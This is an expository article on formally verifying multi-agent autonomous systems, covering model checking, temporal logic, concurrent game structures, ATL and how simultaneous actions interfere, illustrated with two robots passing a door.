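# Formal verification of multi-agent autonomous systems: joint actions, interference and an uncontrolled environment

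## What is modelled and what is checked

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system behaves as its designers require. An engineer describes the system in a precise model, writes the requirement in a logical language, and proves, by hand or by machine, that every possible behaviour of the model meets the requirement. Makers of computer chips and communication protocols have worked this way for decades. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) defines autonomous systems as systems that decide for themselves what to do and when to do it. These are harder to verify, partly because they seldom act alone. A delivery robot, for example, shares its corridor with other robots and with people, all moving at the same time, and its designer cannot control the people.

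In this field, an agent is anything that acts. System agents are those whose behaviour the designer chooses and wants to verify. Anything else that can change the situation, such as a passer-by, another company's machine or the weather, is an environment agent and has its own actions in the model.

The most important technique here is model checking, an automatic search that either proves a property of a model or returns a counterexample. Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and independently Queille and Sifakis in France, proposed it in the early 1980s. Before that, verification mostly meant writing proofs by hand, which worked for small programs but did not scale to large ones (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, *Model Checking*, 2009).

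### Two robots and a door

Two robots, r1 and r2, are in the left room of a building, and a door leads to the right room. In each step, a robot either stays where it is or crosses, and it can cross only if the door is open when the step begins. Only one robot fits through the doorway at a time. In each step, a person may also close the door, reopen it or leave it alone. If the door closes on a crossing robot, the robot is jammed.

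To keep the example small, robots cross only from left to right, and a jammed robot stays jammed and keeps the door from moving. The robots are the system agents and the person is the environment agent. The designer wants no robot ever to be jammed and r1 eventually to reach the right-hand room.

Real robots and doors are more complicated than this, but Merz, in *An introduction to model checking*, advises starting with a rough abstraction, getting the first results quickly, and then adding realistic features one at a time.

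### States, steps and runs

A state consists of all the facts the model includes at a given moment. Here there are three: where r1 is (left, right or jammed), where r2 is (the same three options), and whether the door is open. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conceivable states. The model leaves out everything else, such as the robots' speed, the weight of the door and the person's mood.

An action is what an agent does in one step, such as crossing or closing the door. The transition relation is the set of pairs (state, next state) that the model allows. Merz's formal definition has four parts: a set Q of states, a subset I of initial states, a set E of action labels, and a relation δ containing the triples (q, e, q′) for which action e can take the system from q to q′. Removing the action labels from these triples gives the pairs in the transition relation.

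If both robots start on the left with the door open, there are six possible next states. If the person leaves the door alone, both robots may stay on the left, or either r1 or r2 may move to the right. If the person closes the door, both robots may stay on the left, or either r1 or r2 may become jammed. Working through the remaining states in the same way gives 12 reachable states and 28 pairs in the transition relation. The other six conceivable states, in which both robots are jammed or a robot is jammed in an open door, are unreachable.

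A model is nondeterministic if it allows several next states without specifying which will occur. It does not assign probabilities to these states, so a person closing a door is represented as possible, but not as likely or unlikely. Modellers use nondeterminism to represent events the model cannot predict or choices the designer has not yet made.

A run is an infinite sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows the transition relation at every step. A state is reachable if some run passes through it. Runs are infinite because controllers of lifts or robots have no natural last step, so Merz requires every state to have at least one successor. Where nothing else can happen, the modeller adds a step that changes nothing. In the jammed states of the doorway, for example, a robot is stuck and the only possible step leads back to the same state. Verification engineers call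 this a deadlock.

### Always, eventually, next

Requirements about runs must be written in a language that can express time. Amir Pnueli suggested temporal logic for this in 1977, and the version now called linear temporal logic adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". Most of what follows needs only three of them.

| Symbol | Read as | True at a point in a run if | Doorway example |
|---|---|---|---|
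| G p | always p | p holds now and at every later point | G ¬jammed: no robot is ever jammed |
| F p | eventually p | p holds now or at some later point | F right₁: r1 reaches the right room |
| X p | next p | p holds one step later | X open: the door is open after this step |

The operators can be combined. G(closed ∧ left₁ → X left₁) means that whenever the door is closed and r1 is on the left, r1 is still on the left one step later. This is true of the doorway because crossing needs an open door. GF open means that the door is open infinitely often, which is much weaker than always being open. Many practical requirements have the same form as Merz's stock example for a shared resource, G(request → F granted), which means that every request is eventually granted.

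A formula is true or false of a single run, and it holds for the system only if it is true of every run. So F right₁ does not follow from the fact that r1 *can* reach the right room. Other temporal logics have separate symbols for "along some future" and "along all futures", which let an engineer state that possibility as a property.

G ¬jammed is a safety property ("nothing bad ever happens") and F right₁ is a liveness property ("something good eventually happens"). Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned these slogans into definitions. With a safety property, any run that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair the damage. With a liveness property, no finite beginning is beyond remedy: whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still satisfy it. If r1 has dawdled in the left room for a thousand steps, it may yet cross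 in the next one. (The continuation can be any sequence of states at all, including sequences the model rules out. That is why F right₁ counts as a liveness property even though a jammed r1 has no way out in this particular model.)

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "r1 reaches the right room, and nobody is jammed before it does" combines the safety property that nobody is jammed before r1 arrives with the liveness property that r1 eventually arrives.

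Someone watching the robots can detect a safety violation when it happens, but never a liveness violation, because however long r1 has waited, its wait could still end.

It is also easy to satisfy one half of a specification by giving up on the other. Robots that never move are never jammed.

### What the search does

For a property of the form "always P", where P concerns single states, the search is simple enough to do on paper. The program keeps a record of the states it has seen and a list of those still to examine, starting with the initial states. It takes a state from the list, checks P there, and adds any next states it hasn't seen before. If P fails, the path to that state is the counterexample. If the list runs out without a failure, P holds in every reachable state, which proves the property. The search always ends if the number of states is finite.

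In the doorway example, the check ends almost at once. The starting state is fine, but r1 is jammed in one of its six successors. The counterexample is a single step in which r1 crosses while the person closes the door.

Liveness takes more work to check because a counterexample has to be an infinite run. In a finite model, it is enough to look for a path that ends in a cycle and along which the good thing never happens. For F right₁, the simplest such path is one where everyone does nothing forever. This shows the designer that the model doesn't require r1 to try to cross. The designer can fix this by adding a policy, a rule that gives r1's action in each state, such as "cross whenever the door is open". Running the search again then finds another counterexample, in which the person closes the door during the first step while r1 is trying to cross, and r1 gets stuck. Clarke and colleagues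 report that some people use model checkers only for these counterexamples. They are useful because they help the designer see what to change, which a bare "no" would not do.

Merz's example is a lift whose passengers may call it from any other floor at any moment. The model checker Spin confirmed that the lift never leaves the range of real floors and never passes a floor where someone is waiting. The search covered 6,151 states with four floors and 194,556 with six, a small example of the growth known as state explosion. With six floors, checking that a call from the first floor is eventually answered took roughly eight times as long as checking the two safety conditions. It also required the condition that no part of the model may stay idle forever when it could act. Without such a condition, a liveness property such as this one can fail simply because nothing ever moves.

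### How a proof differs from a test

A test shows what the system did in one run, under conditions that someone chose. If the stand-in for the person in the doorway always waited until the robots were through, the tester would never see a jam, even after thousands of trials.

The gap between testing and model checking matters most when a failure needs an unlikely combination of events. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes such a failure in DynamoDB, a database that copies customers' data across several data centres. The designer of its replication mechanism had injected faults through a simulated network, stress-tested the system for long periods on real hardware, and written informal proofs that caught several early mistakes. A model checker then found that a particular sequence of failures and recoveries, interleaved with other work, could lose data. The bug had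 passed design reviews, code reviews and all the testing. The shortest run that exhibits it has 35 high-level steps, and it is hard to imagine anybody scripting them as a test case. The checker found the bug because Amazon's engineers had modelled the environment, including disk errors, crashes and the actions of human operators, and the search tried these events in every order.

The same kind of problem occurs in autonomous vehicles. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a vehicle with three components: a path planner, a safety system that brakes hard when the vehicle strays from its path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limits how fast it steers the wheels at low speed. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit makes the vehicle stray, so the safety system brakes. The lower speed tightens the steering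 limit further, and the vehicle can end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Each component works as its designer intended, and the analysis traced the fault to an unlucky choice of parameters.

A proof covers every run *of the model*, but not what the modeller left out. The doorway model omits slipping wheels, a rubber edge on the door that might protect a robot, and people who prop the door open with a chair. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to the model, and that whether the real system matches it is a separate question. Merz adds that a rough model can also mislead when it reports an error, since the error may come from the simplification and not from the system.

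Simulated robots also perform differently from real ones, and *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, lists friction, material deformation and sensor noise among the causes. A simulation is itself a model, usually more detailed than a model checker can handle, and engineers sample only some of its runs. Model checking uses a less detailed model so that it can cover every run.

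Modellers must judge how much detail to leave out, and some teams test that judgement. In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025) divided the continuous motion of several mobile robots into discrete steps and checked the resulting model for collisions, deadlocks and failure to reach the goal. They then ran matching robot code in simulation, and the results matched the checker's predictions, including rare safety problems that ordinary simulation does not always reveal. This is encouraging, but the comparison did not include physical robots. Amazon compares the model with the live system. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe a tool, built in 2023, that checks whether the formal model allows the behaviour recorded in the logs of running services.

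### What the doorway leaves open

The small model above ignored some difficulties, and the first is deciding which actions can happen together. Its list of six next states left out the case in which both robots cross at once. The doorway fits only one, so the modeller has to exclude the combination, let one robot through, or let neither through. Crossing while the door closes is also a clash, but the modeller should not exclude it, because the resulting jam could still happen in the building. Models in which all agents choose at once, called concurrent game structures, have to specify what happens for every such combination.

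A bare transition relation lists all 28 pairs alike, without showing which alternatives r1 chooses and which the person chooses. A designer can rewrite r1's program, but closing the door is an uncontrollable action, which the system can neither choose nor forbid. A verdict that mixes the two kinds of choice is hard to act on.

If the person may do anything, they can shut the door in the same step in which a robot crosses. The only sure way to prevent a jam is then to keep both robots in the left room forever, which means r1 never arrives. Fisher and colleagues settle for a weaker result. Because no model of the real world is ever precise, they let the environment do anything and verify only that the agent never picks an option it *believes* will end badly, even if the outcome turns out to be bad. The alternative is to assume something about the person, for instance that nobody closes a door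 on a moving robot, and to prove the stronger result for as long as people behave that way.

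## How the actions of all agents make one step

The doorway's transition relation alone does not distinguish the robots' choices from the person's. To separate them, a model has to include every agent's options and the result of each combination of options.

### Concurrent game structures

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), defined a model of this kind for open systems, whose behaviour depends on their surroundings as well as on their own state. Their concurrent game structure consists of:

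- a number k of players, which are the agents, the environment included;
- a finite set Q of states;
- a finite set of propositions, such as "the door is open", and a function π that gives the ones true in each state;
- for each agent a and each state q, a number dₐ(q) of moves available to a in q, always at least one;
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and one move for every agent and returns the next state.

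A joint action consists of one move for each agent. Alur and colleagues number the moves. Stoica and Stoica (2018), in *Generating an ATL Model Checker using an Attribute Grammar*, adapted the definition to allow names instead, which are easier to read.

At the start of the doorway example, each robot can stay or cross, and the person can leave the door alone or close it, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint actions. The function δ must be defined for all eight, including the two in which both robots cross. We assume for now that in those two cases the robots bump into each other and both stay in the left room.

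| r1 | r2 | Person leaves the door alone | Person closes the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | both left, open | both left, closed |
| cross | stay | r1 right, open | r1 jammed, closed |
| stay | cross | r2 right, open | r2 jammed, closed |
| cross | cross | both left, open | both left, closed |

The eight joint actions lead to the same six next states as before. Across all 12 reachable states, 30 joint actions produce the 28 pairs of the transition relation.

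Because δ is a function, a joint action has exactly one result. The system can still be nondeterministic, but only through the agents' choices of action. If a modeller can't predict the result of a joint action, perhaps because one robot sometimes gets through ahead of the other, they have to assign that choice to an agent, such as an extra one called "nature". *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi, 2013) uses a looser definition, in which the transition function returns a set of possible next states.

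Alur and colleagues also allow every combination of the available moves, so one agent's choice never removes an option from another. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) goes further and lets every agent pick any action in any state. The transition function then has to give some harmless result for actions that are pointless in the current state, such as crossing from a room the robot has already left.

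### What a group of agents can ensure

Once each choice is assigned to either the system or the environment, we can require that the system be able to choose so that a property holds whatever the environment does. Alur and colleagues designed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to express such requirements, which go beyond whether a property holds on every run or on some run.

The new symbol is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a set of agents, often called a coalition. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means "the agents in A can ensure ψ whatever the others do". In ATL, each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ comes directly before one temporal operator, which may be X (next), G (always) or U (until). The formula p U q means that q eventually holds and p holds until then, so F q ("eventually q") is short for "true U q". Formulas can contain other formulas. For example, a formula with G can describe what an agent could do from every state it might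 reach.

The exact meaning rests on strategies. A strategy for an agent is a function that takes the history of states so far and returns one of the agent's available moves. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the members of A have strategies, one each, such that ψ holds on every run that starts there and on which they follow those strategies. For a single step this comes down to two quantifiers:

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p is true in state q if and only if the agents in A have moves such that, for all moves of the other agents, p is true in the state that δ returns.

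If A contains every agent, none is left to interfere, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "on some run". If A is empty, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "on every run". Here are some results for the doorway when both robots start on the left with the door open.

| Formula | True? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨r1, r2⟩⟩ G ¬jammed | yes | both robots stay where they are forever |
| ⟨⟨r1, r2⟩⟩ F right₁ | no | the person can close the door in the first step and leave it closed |
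| ⟨⟨r1, r2, person⟩⟩ F right₁ | yes | r1 crosses while the other two do nothing |
| ⟨⟨r1, person⟩⟩ F right₁ | no | r2 can cross whenever r1 does |

The formula in the last row is false even though the person is now helping, because "whatever the others do" includes the case where r2 sets off at the same moment as r1 every time and the two bump forever. It would be true if the modeller had filled in one row of the earlier table differently, so that δ gave r1 the right of way.

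Alur and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with the cache-coherence protocol of the Gigamax multiprocessor, which must guarantee that no processor is permanently denied access to a memory cell. An earlier verification expressed this as "it is always the case that on some future run processor a reads, and on some future run it writes". That formula is true even if a gets access only when all the other processors cooperate. Replacing the two "some future run" clauses with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write changes the requirement so that a must be able to get access no matter what the others do.

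When agents choose at the same moment, there can be outcomes that one side can't force and the other can't prevent. Suppose r2 is already in the right room and r1 is alone on the left with the door open. Let p be "r1 is still on the left and the door is open, or r1 is jammed". Then p comes true if r1 crosses and the person closes the door, or if r1 stays and the person leaves it open. The person can't ensure p without knowing r1's move, and r1 can't ensure ¬p without knowing the person's. If the two took turns, either the person could ensure p or r1 could ensure ¬p, because turn-based games of this sort are determined, meaning that one of the two sides always has a winning strategy.

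What the environment can enforce also depends on how fast it reacts. In another example from Alur and colleagues, a process controls a variable x and its environment controls a variable y. In one version, the environment sets y to true or false independently of what the process is doing to x. In the other, it can see the new value of x within the same step, so it can also choose to copy that value or set y to its opposite. The two versions have exactly the same runs, but only in the second does the environment have a strategy to keep x and y equal forever.

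In the doorway example, this is the difference between a person who decides in advance and one who watches the robots and slams the door on whichever moves. The difference doesn't affect what the robots can ensure, because the definition of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X fixes the robots' moves first and then considers every move the person could make. A guarantee proved against the person who decides in advance therefore also holds against the one who watches. Seeing the robots' moves first only adds to what the person can ensure.

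ATL formulas can state that a strategy exists but can't refer to a particular one. Mogavero and colleagues study Strategy Logic, which has variables for strategies and can therefore state that two agents use the same one. This condition is realistic for a fleet of identical robots, but it prevents them from getting through the doorway. If r1 and r2 follow the same strategy from the same starting point, they always try to cross together or stay together, so neither ever gets through, even if the person cooperates fully.

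### Local states and protocols

In a concurrent game structure, a strategy may use the whole state, but a real robot may not know whether a door behind it is open. Interpreted systems, a model that researchers first used to reason about knowledge, give each agent a limited view of the state.

MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, is built on this model. As Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, define it, each agent has

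- a finite set of local states;
- a finite set of actions;
- a protocol, which maps each local state to the actions the agent may take there (at least one);
- an evolution function, which maps the agent's local state and the joint action to its next local state.

The environment is agent number 0 and also has all four parts. A global state is the list of all agents' local states. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* explains that the environment's local state holds everything relevant that is not in the other agents' local states. In each step, all agents use what they can see to pick an action that their protocols allow, and then each updates its local state based on the actions of all agents. Belardinelli and colleagues suggest giving every agent a "skip" action that changes nothing, which guarantees that some step is always possible.

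In Lomuscio and colleagues' introductory example, a sender has to get one bit to a receiver over an unreliable channel. The sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives, and the receiver, once it has the bit, keeps sending acknowledgements. The channel is the environment, and it has four actions available in every state: let messages through in both directions, only from sender to receiver, only from receiver to sender, or in neither direction. The sender's evolution function records an acknowledgement only when the receiver sends one and the environment lets the receiver's messages through in the same step.

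An agent in such a model knows a fact if the fact is true in every reachable global state that looks the same to the agent as the current one. When the bit is 0 and the sender has received the receiver's acknowledgement, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit is 0. But the receiver can't tell whether its acknowledgement arrived, so the two never reach common knowledge, in which each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

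When the doorway is modelled as an interpreted system, the door's position belongs to the environment, and r1's local state is only "left", "right" or "jammed". Its protocol therefore can't contain the rule "cross only if the door is open", and has to allow both staying and crossing whenever r1 is on the left. The person's actions can indicate the door's position if they have different names when it is open ("keep open" and "close") and when it is closed ("keep shut" and "reopen"). If r1 chooses "cross" and r2 stays put, r1's evolution function then moves r1 to the right room on "keep open", jams it on "close", and leaves it on the left on "keep shut" or "reopen". MCMAS also lets the modeller make some of the environment's variables visible to particular agents, so r1 could be given the equivalent of a door sensor.

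Limited views also change what ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means. Without the sensor, r1 cannot carry out the strategy "cross whenever the door is open", since it would have to act differently in situations it cannot tell apart. A strategy is uniform if it always picks the same action in the same local state. Lomuscio and colleagues read ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ as "A has a strategy to enforce ψ" only if strategies must be uniform. Otherwise, the formula means only that the agents may be able to bring ψ about, perhaps by guessing correctly.

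### A repair shop in first-order logic

The models so far have finitely many states, which makes them awkward for a warehouse or repair shop with no fixed limit on the number of items passing through. First-order logic can describe such a place with a few general rules about "any item i". The situation calculus is a first-order language for describing change. Every change results from an action, and a situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Pearce used it in *Situation Calculus-based Programs for Representing and Reasoning about Game Structures* for games in which only one agent acts at a time.

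The same three researchers later extended this to simultaneous moves with a neat device. In *Situation Calculus Game Structures and GDL*, there is only one action, tick(m₁, …, mₙ), with a slot for each agent's move. The modeller writes a condition LegalM(agent, move, s) for each agent and type of move, stating when the move is legal in situation s. The precondition of the whole step is the conjunction of these:

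Poss(tick(m₁, …, mₙ), s) ≡ LegalM(Ag₁, m₁, s) ∧ … ∧ LegalM(Agₙ, mₙ, s)

In the repair shop example, Ag₁ is the environment, Ag₂ is a repairing robot and Ag₃ is a shipper. The environment may make item i arrive if i is not in the shop. The robot may repair i if i is in the shop, and the shipper may ship i if it has been repaired. Any agent may wait. One axiom for each changeable fact determines how a step affects that fact. An item is in the shop after a step if it arrived in that step, or if it was already there and the shipper did not ship it. It counts as repaired if the robot has just repaired it, or if it was repaired before and has not just arrived again. The axiom for "shipped" has the same form.

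Starting from an empty shop, a run might begin like this:

1. tick(arrive(1), wait, wait) puts item 1 in the shop.
2. tick(arrive(2), repair(1), wait) puts item 2 in the shop, and item 1 is now repaired.
3. tick(arrive(3), repair(2), ship(1)) brings in item 3, repairs item 2 and sends off item 1.

In the third step all the agents act at once, but on different items, so the joint effect is the three separate effects added together. De Giacomo and colleagues remark that this is true in many cases, namely when the actions don't interfere with each other.

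They also state what the agents can ensure. The robot alone can ensure that every item that arrives is eventually repaired. This holds even though the environment may deliver a new item in every step, because the robot can work through the items in order of arrival and no more than one joins the queue at a time. The robot and the shipper together can ensure that every item is eventually shipped. The shipper can't do so alone, since the robot might wait forever. (Their version of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X has an extra condition, that the agents outside A have at least one legal move as well. Otherwise "for all their moves" would be true simply because they had none.)

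The precondition checks each slot separately, so it can allow actions that conflict. In the example as printed, item 1 is out of the shop after step 3 but still counts as repaired, so the environment may bring it back and the shipper may ship it again in the same step. The axioms then make item 1 both shipped and in the shop. In a variant that De Giacomo and colleagues introduce for another purpose, shipping an item cancels its "repaired" status, so the second shipment would be illegal after the same three steps.

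### All at once or one at a time

Many verification models allow only one action per step. In the interleaved interpreted systems of *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), each step consists of one local action. An agent's next local state depends only on its own action, and agents that take no part in a step keep their current state. The search then covers every possible order of the actions.

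Agents in interleaved models can still cooperate through shared events. In the asynchronous systems described in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025), each agent has its own set of events. An event that belongs to one agent changes only that agent, while an event that belongs to several happens to all of them in one step. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) gives an example with two trains and a controller, in which a train may move alone, with the other train, with the controller, or with both.

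A concurrent game structure can imitate models like these. For strict turn-taking, an agent's only move is "skip" when it isn't that agent's turn. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) does this for a game in which a runner moves through a network while a demon destroys its links. For steps in no fixed order, Alur and colleagues add a player called the scheduler, whose move selects the agent that acts next. A fairness condition prevents the scheduler from passing over any agent forever. *Asynchronous Games on Petri Nets and ATL* (Adobbati, Bernardinello and Pomello, 2021) translates games on Petri nets, a notation for distributed processes without a common clock, into concurrent game structures. For strategies without memory and a fragment of ATL, a formula is true of the net exactly when it is true of the translation.

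Whether agents move one at a time or simultaneously can change which states they can reach. Suppose two robots face each other in a corridor, in neighbouring cells that hold one robot each. If they move one at a time, neither can go forward, because the next cell is occupied. If they move simultaneously, each can enter the cell the other is leaving, so they swap places. This is physically impossible in a narrow corridor, but a check that no two robots are ever in the same cell would miss it. De Giacomo and colleagues deal with this in an example where two guards chase a fugitive around a 5 × 5 grid. The guards win if one of them lands on the fugitive's square, or if a guard and the fugitive cross paths in a simultaneous move. Detecting a crossing requires a separate rule that compares the two moves.

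When every place on a roundabout is taken, the agents can move, but only if they all move at the same time. An interleaved model can include this joint move only if the modeller explicitly adds it as a shared event.

Lifting a table is similar. In a simultaneous model, δ can raise the table if both robots lift and tip it over if only one does. Alur and colleagues give an abstract version, in which one process's move changes y only if the other process changes x in the same step. If the robots lift one at a time, the first to lift tips the table in every run. A shared event "lift together" avoids this, but it can only happen when both robots take part. The case where one robot lifts, wrongly expecting the other to lift too, is therefore missing unless the modeller adds it separately. The simultaneous model already includes this case because δ has to cover every combination of actions.

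Covering every combination of actions takes a lot of computation. Ten robots with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions in a single state, compared with 50 individual actions if they move one at a time. Interleaved models also allow reduction methods that skip redundant orderings. The choice of model also depends on the kind of system. Stoica and Stoica note that most hardware follows a clock, which suits simultaneous steps, while the components of concurrent software run on different processors or take turns on one.

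Robots and people share no clock, and their actions take time. If the doorway's modeller switches to interleaved steps and changes nothing else, r1 crosses in one step and the person closes the door in another. No robot is ever jammed in this model, so a model checker would prove G ¬jammed even though jams happen in the real building. To represent the jam, the modeller has to split crossing into two actions, entering the doorway and leaving it, so that the person can close the door in between.

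## When actions taken at the same moment interfere

Because the number of joint actions grows quickly, modellers usually describe each agent's action separately and calculate the joint result from the parts. This worked in the repair shop because the robot and the shipper handled different items. The method fails when two actions interfere, either because one spoils the other's precondition or effect, or because both need something only one can have.

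Most of the theory of interference comes from automated planning, a branch of AI whose programs search for actions that lead from a given state to a goal. Planners often describe actions in the notation of STRIPS, which dates from 1971. A state is the set of facts that are true in it. An action a has a set Pre(a) of preconditions, a set Add(a) of facts it makes true and a set Del(a) of facts it makes false. An agent can take the action in state s if s contains all of Pre(a), and the next state is then

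(s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a),

which is s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. When r1 crosses in the doorway example, the preconditions are left₁ and open, and the action deletes left₁ and adds right₁.

### Kinds of interference

Blum and Furst (1997), in *Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis*, introduced Graphplan, a planner that can schedule several actions in one time step provided they don't interfere. Planners call two actions that can't share a step mutually exclusive, or mutex for short. Nau, in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, lists three reasons for this:

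- contradictory effects: one action makes a fact true and the other makes it false;
- a deleted precondition: one action makes false a fact that the other needs;
- incompatible preconditions: the actions need facts that can't be true together.

In Nau's household example, one action deletes a precondition of another. Carrying out the garbage by hand leaves the hands dirty, and cooking dinner requires clean hands. Similarly, in an example from Blum and Furst, nobody can load Alex into a rocket in London in the same step that the rocket flies to Paris.

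Loading Alex into a rocket in London and loading Jason into the same rocket in Paris have incompatible preconditions, because the rocket is in only one place at a time. Neither action's definition states this, so if the initial state wrongly put the rocket in both cities, both loadings would be possible. Graphplan derives such incompatibilities step by step from the initial state. It finds many but not all of them, since finding them all can be as hard as finding a plan. A model checker that examines one state at a time doesn't need them, because at most one of the two actions is available in any state it reaches.

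Competition for a resource is harder to detect, because the resource may not appear in the model. *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions* (Boutilier and Brafman, 2011) mentions a communication line that can't carry messages from both ends at once. The same problem arises if r1 and r2 cross the doorway together. Their actions are independent by all three of Nau's criteria: neither deletes anything the other needs, their preconditions are compatible, and right₁ doesn't contradict right₂. Adding up their effects therefore puts both robots in the right room. But the doorway is too narrow for both, and its width isn't among the model's facts, so the modeller has to add a rule for it. According to Bofill, Espasa and Villaret (2016), very few works deal with incompatible actions in planning with resources.

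Fox and Long's planning language, set out in *PDDL2.1* (2011), can represent quantities, and its definition of interference is deliberately strict. Leaving numbers aside, two actions a and b don't interfere if

Add(a) ∩ Del(b) = Add(b) ∩ Del(a) = ∅ and

Pre(a) ∩ (Add(b) ∪ Del(b)) = Pre(b) ∩ (Add(a) ∪ Del(a)) = ∅.

The first line rules out contradictory effects. The second, known as the "no moving targets" rule, prohibits an action from changing any fact that a simultaneous action tests, even if the change is harmless. This applies to adding facts as well as deleting them, because a precondition may require a fact to be false.

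The rule also forbids some harmless combinations. Suppose one action needs p or q, and another needs p and deletes it. If p and q are both true, the first action is still possible after the second, but the two cannot share a step. *PDDL2.1* accepts this because the check has to be fast, and a more exact one would seem to require trying every possible order. Bofill and colleagues note that planners, also for efficiency, decide whether actions interfere without looking at the current state.

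The rule can be too strict or too lax when actions involve quantities. It allows two actions to decrease the same number at once, because the order of subtractions does not affect the total, but it forbids an action to test a number that another is changing. Suppose two robots each draw one unit of charge from a shared battery. If each first checks that a unit is available, the rule forbids them to draw at the same moment, even when the battery holds a hundred units. If neither checks, the rule allows both to draw from a battery that holds only one unit.

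Strict rules about simultaneous actions can also make plans worse. *TALplanner in IPC-2002* (2011) describes a planner whose own logic lets an action use a fact at the moment it becomes true. To enter a competition that used PDDL2.1, the planner had to leave a gap of 0.001 time units between the fact becoming true and the action using it, so its plans were sometimes slightly worse than necessary.

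### Any order or all at once

Blum and Furst want the actions in a time step to be possible in any order with the same outcome. Banning interference achieves this. *Extracting Lifted Mutual Exclusion Invariants from Temporal Planning Domains* (2017) states that, under the no-moving-targets rule, if all the actions in a set are possible in a state and no two of them interfere, then taking them one after another leads to the same state as taking them together. But Rintanen, Heljanko and Niemelä point out in *Planning as satisfiability* that a parallel plan of this kind is shorthand for one or more sequential plans, and isn't meant to represent actions that really happen at the same time. Using this shorthand makes the search faster.

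A model of robots and people needs to represent actions that truly happen at the same time. For such actions, it is more natural to test whether their effects are consistent, meaning that no fact becomes both true and false, than whether the actions can be done in any order. A set of actions can pass either test and fail the other.

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Planning with Partial Observability and Interacting Actions* (Shekhar, 2021) describes a building that locks once it detects an agent entering. If two agents enter together, both get in and the building locks, so the effects of their actions are consistent. If they enter one after the other, in either order, the first locks the second out. Boutilier and Brafman give the example of a program that copies variable p to q and q to p at the same time. If p is 1 and q is 0, the variables swap values. If the program copies them one at a time,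 both end up as 1 or both as 0, depending on which copy comes first.

For the opposite case, Rintanen and colleagues use conditional effects, which occur only if a stated condition is true when the action begins. We can picture their abstract example as two lamps, a and b, that are both off. The first controller's action switches a on and b off if both lamps are off, and switches a on if b is on. The second controller's action is the same with the lamps exchanged. If the controllers act one after the other, in either order, both lamps end up on. If they act together, both lamps are off when the actions begin, so one action sets a on and b off while the other sets a off and b on, which is a contradiction.

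Rintanen and colleagues prove that STRIPS actions without conditional effects, if all are possible in the current state, pass the any-order test exactly when their effects are consistent and none falsifies another's precondition. For such actions, the two tests therefore differ only when one action falsifies another's precondition. As the locking building shows, a falsified precondition need not matter when the agents act at the same moment.

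A joint action can pass the consistency test and still be physically impossible. In another of Shekhar's examples, one agent sails a boat to A while another sails the same boat to B. "The boat is at A" and "the boat is at B" are separate facts, so logic alone doesn't rule out both being true. Storing the boat's position in one variable with several possible values makes the contradiction visible.

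*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) applies Boutilier and Brafman's version of the consistency test to three robots that move between offices. In one step, one robot leaves an office while the other two enter it, and this joint action counts as consistent. A separate norm, meant to prevent collisions, forbids robots to enter an office that another robot occupies. Both entering robots violate it because the first robot was still in the office when the step began. If the office had been empty, the two could have entered at the same moment without breaking any rule.

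### Excluding the joint action

The most direct remedy is an interference constraint, a rule that removes certain joint actions from the model. Boutilier and Brafman attach these rules to individual actions by giving each action a concurrent-action list alongside its preconditions and effects. A plain entry in the list requires another agent to take an action of that kind in the same step, and an entry with "not" forbids any other agent from doing so. For example, their action for picking up a block has an entry that forbids any other agent from picking up the same block at the same time.

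In the version without conditional effects, a joint action ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ is consistent if

- the preconditions of all the aᵢ are jointly consistent;
- the effects of all the aᵢ are jointly consistent;
- the other actions in the joint action satisfy the concurrent-action list of each aᵢ.

The agents can carry out a consistent joint action in any state where all its preconditions hold. The next state comes from applying all the effects together.

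Conditional effects take the form of "when" clauses. Each clause has conditions on the current state, conditions on what other agents do in the same step, and an extra effect. If an agent lowers one side of a table, for example, that side is always down afterwards. The "when" clause adds that anything on the table falls to the floor if nobody lowers the other side at the same time. For a given state and joint action, exactly one clause of each action is active. (If none of the written clauses applies, an implicit one with no extra effect does.) The joint action is consistent *in that state* if

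- the preconditions, together with the state conditions of the active clauses, are jointly consistent;
- the effects, together with the extra effects of the active clauses, are jointly consistent;
- the joint action satisfies the concurrent-action list of each aᵢ.

The third condition covers only the main lists. Conditions on other agents' actions inside a "when" clause only determine which clause is active, so they don't restrict the joint action.

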